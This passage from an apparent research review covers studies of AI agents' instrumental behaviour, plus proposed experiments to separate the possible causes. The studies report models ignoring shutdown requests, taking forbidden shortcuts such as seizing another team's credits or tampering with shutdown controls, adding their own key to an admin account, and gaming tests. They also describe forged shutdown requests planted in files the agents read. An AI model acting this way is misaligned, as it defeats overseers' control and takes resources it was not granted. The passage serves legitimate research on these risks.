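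On the command-line tasks, two models complied much less when they had no way to verify a shutdown request. Non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from zero to 23% for Fable 5, but fell slightly for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none. A model that ignores shutdown requests may therefore be guarding against forgeries, which an attacker could use to stop a model that always complies.

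Doubt does not explain every case. In the tests based on developers' conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish their work first. When a request cited a nearly exhausted budget, Kimi K3 treated the order to stop as a deadline, writing that it had to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that such explanations do not establish a model's underlying motive.

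### Shortcuts that give an agent more control

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied a wider range of behaviour and varied whether it was useful. In each of their seven office tasks, an agent could follow an official procedure or take a shortcut, such as moving another team's cloud credits to its own team or tampering with the controls that would switch off its machine. Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

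When the official procedure was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, the models took it in 4 of 210 runs. Blocking the official procedure raised this to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in 0.5% if it did not.

This last comparison is the best evidence in these studies that usefulness affects what the models do, because permission stayed the same. However, the usefulness was always for the task at hand, not for some unknown future purpose. In one case, the official procedure left a team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning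 against users, and they state that behaviour alone does not reveal a model's goals.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether models would take control that their task did not require. They had seven models administer a Linux system and watched for actions such as a model adding its own public key to the administrator's account while configuring remote login, which would let it log in again later. Some runs included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. After correcting for errors by the language models that judged the runs, they estimated that power-seeking occurred in 0 to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. Specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of a test without doing what the test's designers wanted, was more pronounced.

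Real incidents are even harder to interpret than tests. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported in October that OpenAI would no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training, after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the following month, describes keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated environments, during research. Internet access would give an agent many real options, whatever its goal. But a model might also go online to look up one answer, or because it wrongly believes it has permission, so the fact that it went online would not show why it did.

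### Telling the causes apart

Researchers could compare the outcome that the planner predicted using DINO-WM with what happened. A language model has no separate component for predicting the next state that an experimenter could inspect or replace. Its written reasoning may give clues, but it may not reflect what caused the action. The method of Richens and colleagues could in principle recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices, but only if the agent is competent at a very wide range of goals.

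An experimenter can instead control what the agent has reason to believe and change one possible cause at a time. Suppose an agent has to process some data on a few servers. It knows that a second task will follow, but not what it will be, and it takes ten extra servers. It may have taken them because it wrongly predicted that the data need them, or because an automatic checker gives higher marks to jobs that use more servers, whatever the result. Or it may have taken them because they would help with most second tasks. Three changes to the set-up would separate these causes.

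| Change | If it mispredicted | If it was gaming the checker | If it wanted options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent measure how many servers the data need | Stops taking extra | Continues | Continues |
| Mark the result, not the number of servers | Continues | Stops taking extra | Continues |
| Announce that extra servers go back before the second task | Continues | Continues | Stops taking extra |

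Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared useful and useless shortcuts in a way that resembles the third change, except that their useful shortcuts helped with the present task. The experimenter would also draw the first task at random from a varied list to find out whether the behaviour serves many goals. An agent could have more than one of these motives, and then no single change would stop the behaviour, so the experimenter would need to combine changes.

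The same set-up could test for imitation and disguise. The experimenter would write documentation that falsely lists fifty more servers in another building, then let the agent choose between that building and one with ten real servers. If the agent chose the building with the fifty listed servers before most kinds of task, it would be pursuing options that do not exist. If it then chose the ten real servers once the documentation was corrected, with the tasks and scoring unchanged, the error would have been hiding a tendency to seek real options.

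Such a test would need many runs because the behaviour is rare. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' baseline condition, the models took the shortcut 4 times in 210 runs. Suppose that, after some change, they never took it in another 210. If the change had no effect, four cases spread at random over the 420 runs would still all fall in the baseline runs about 6% of the time.
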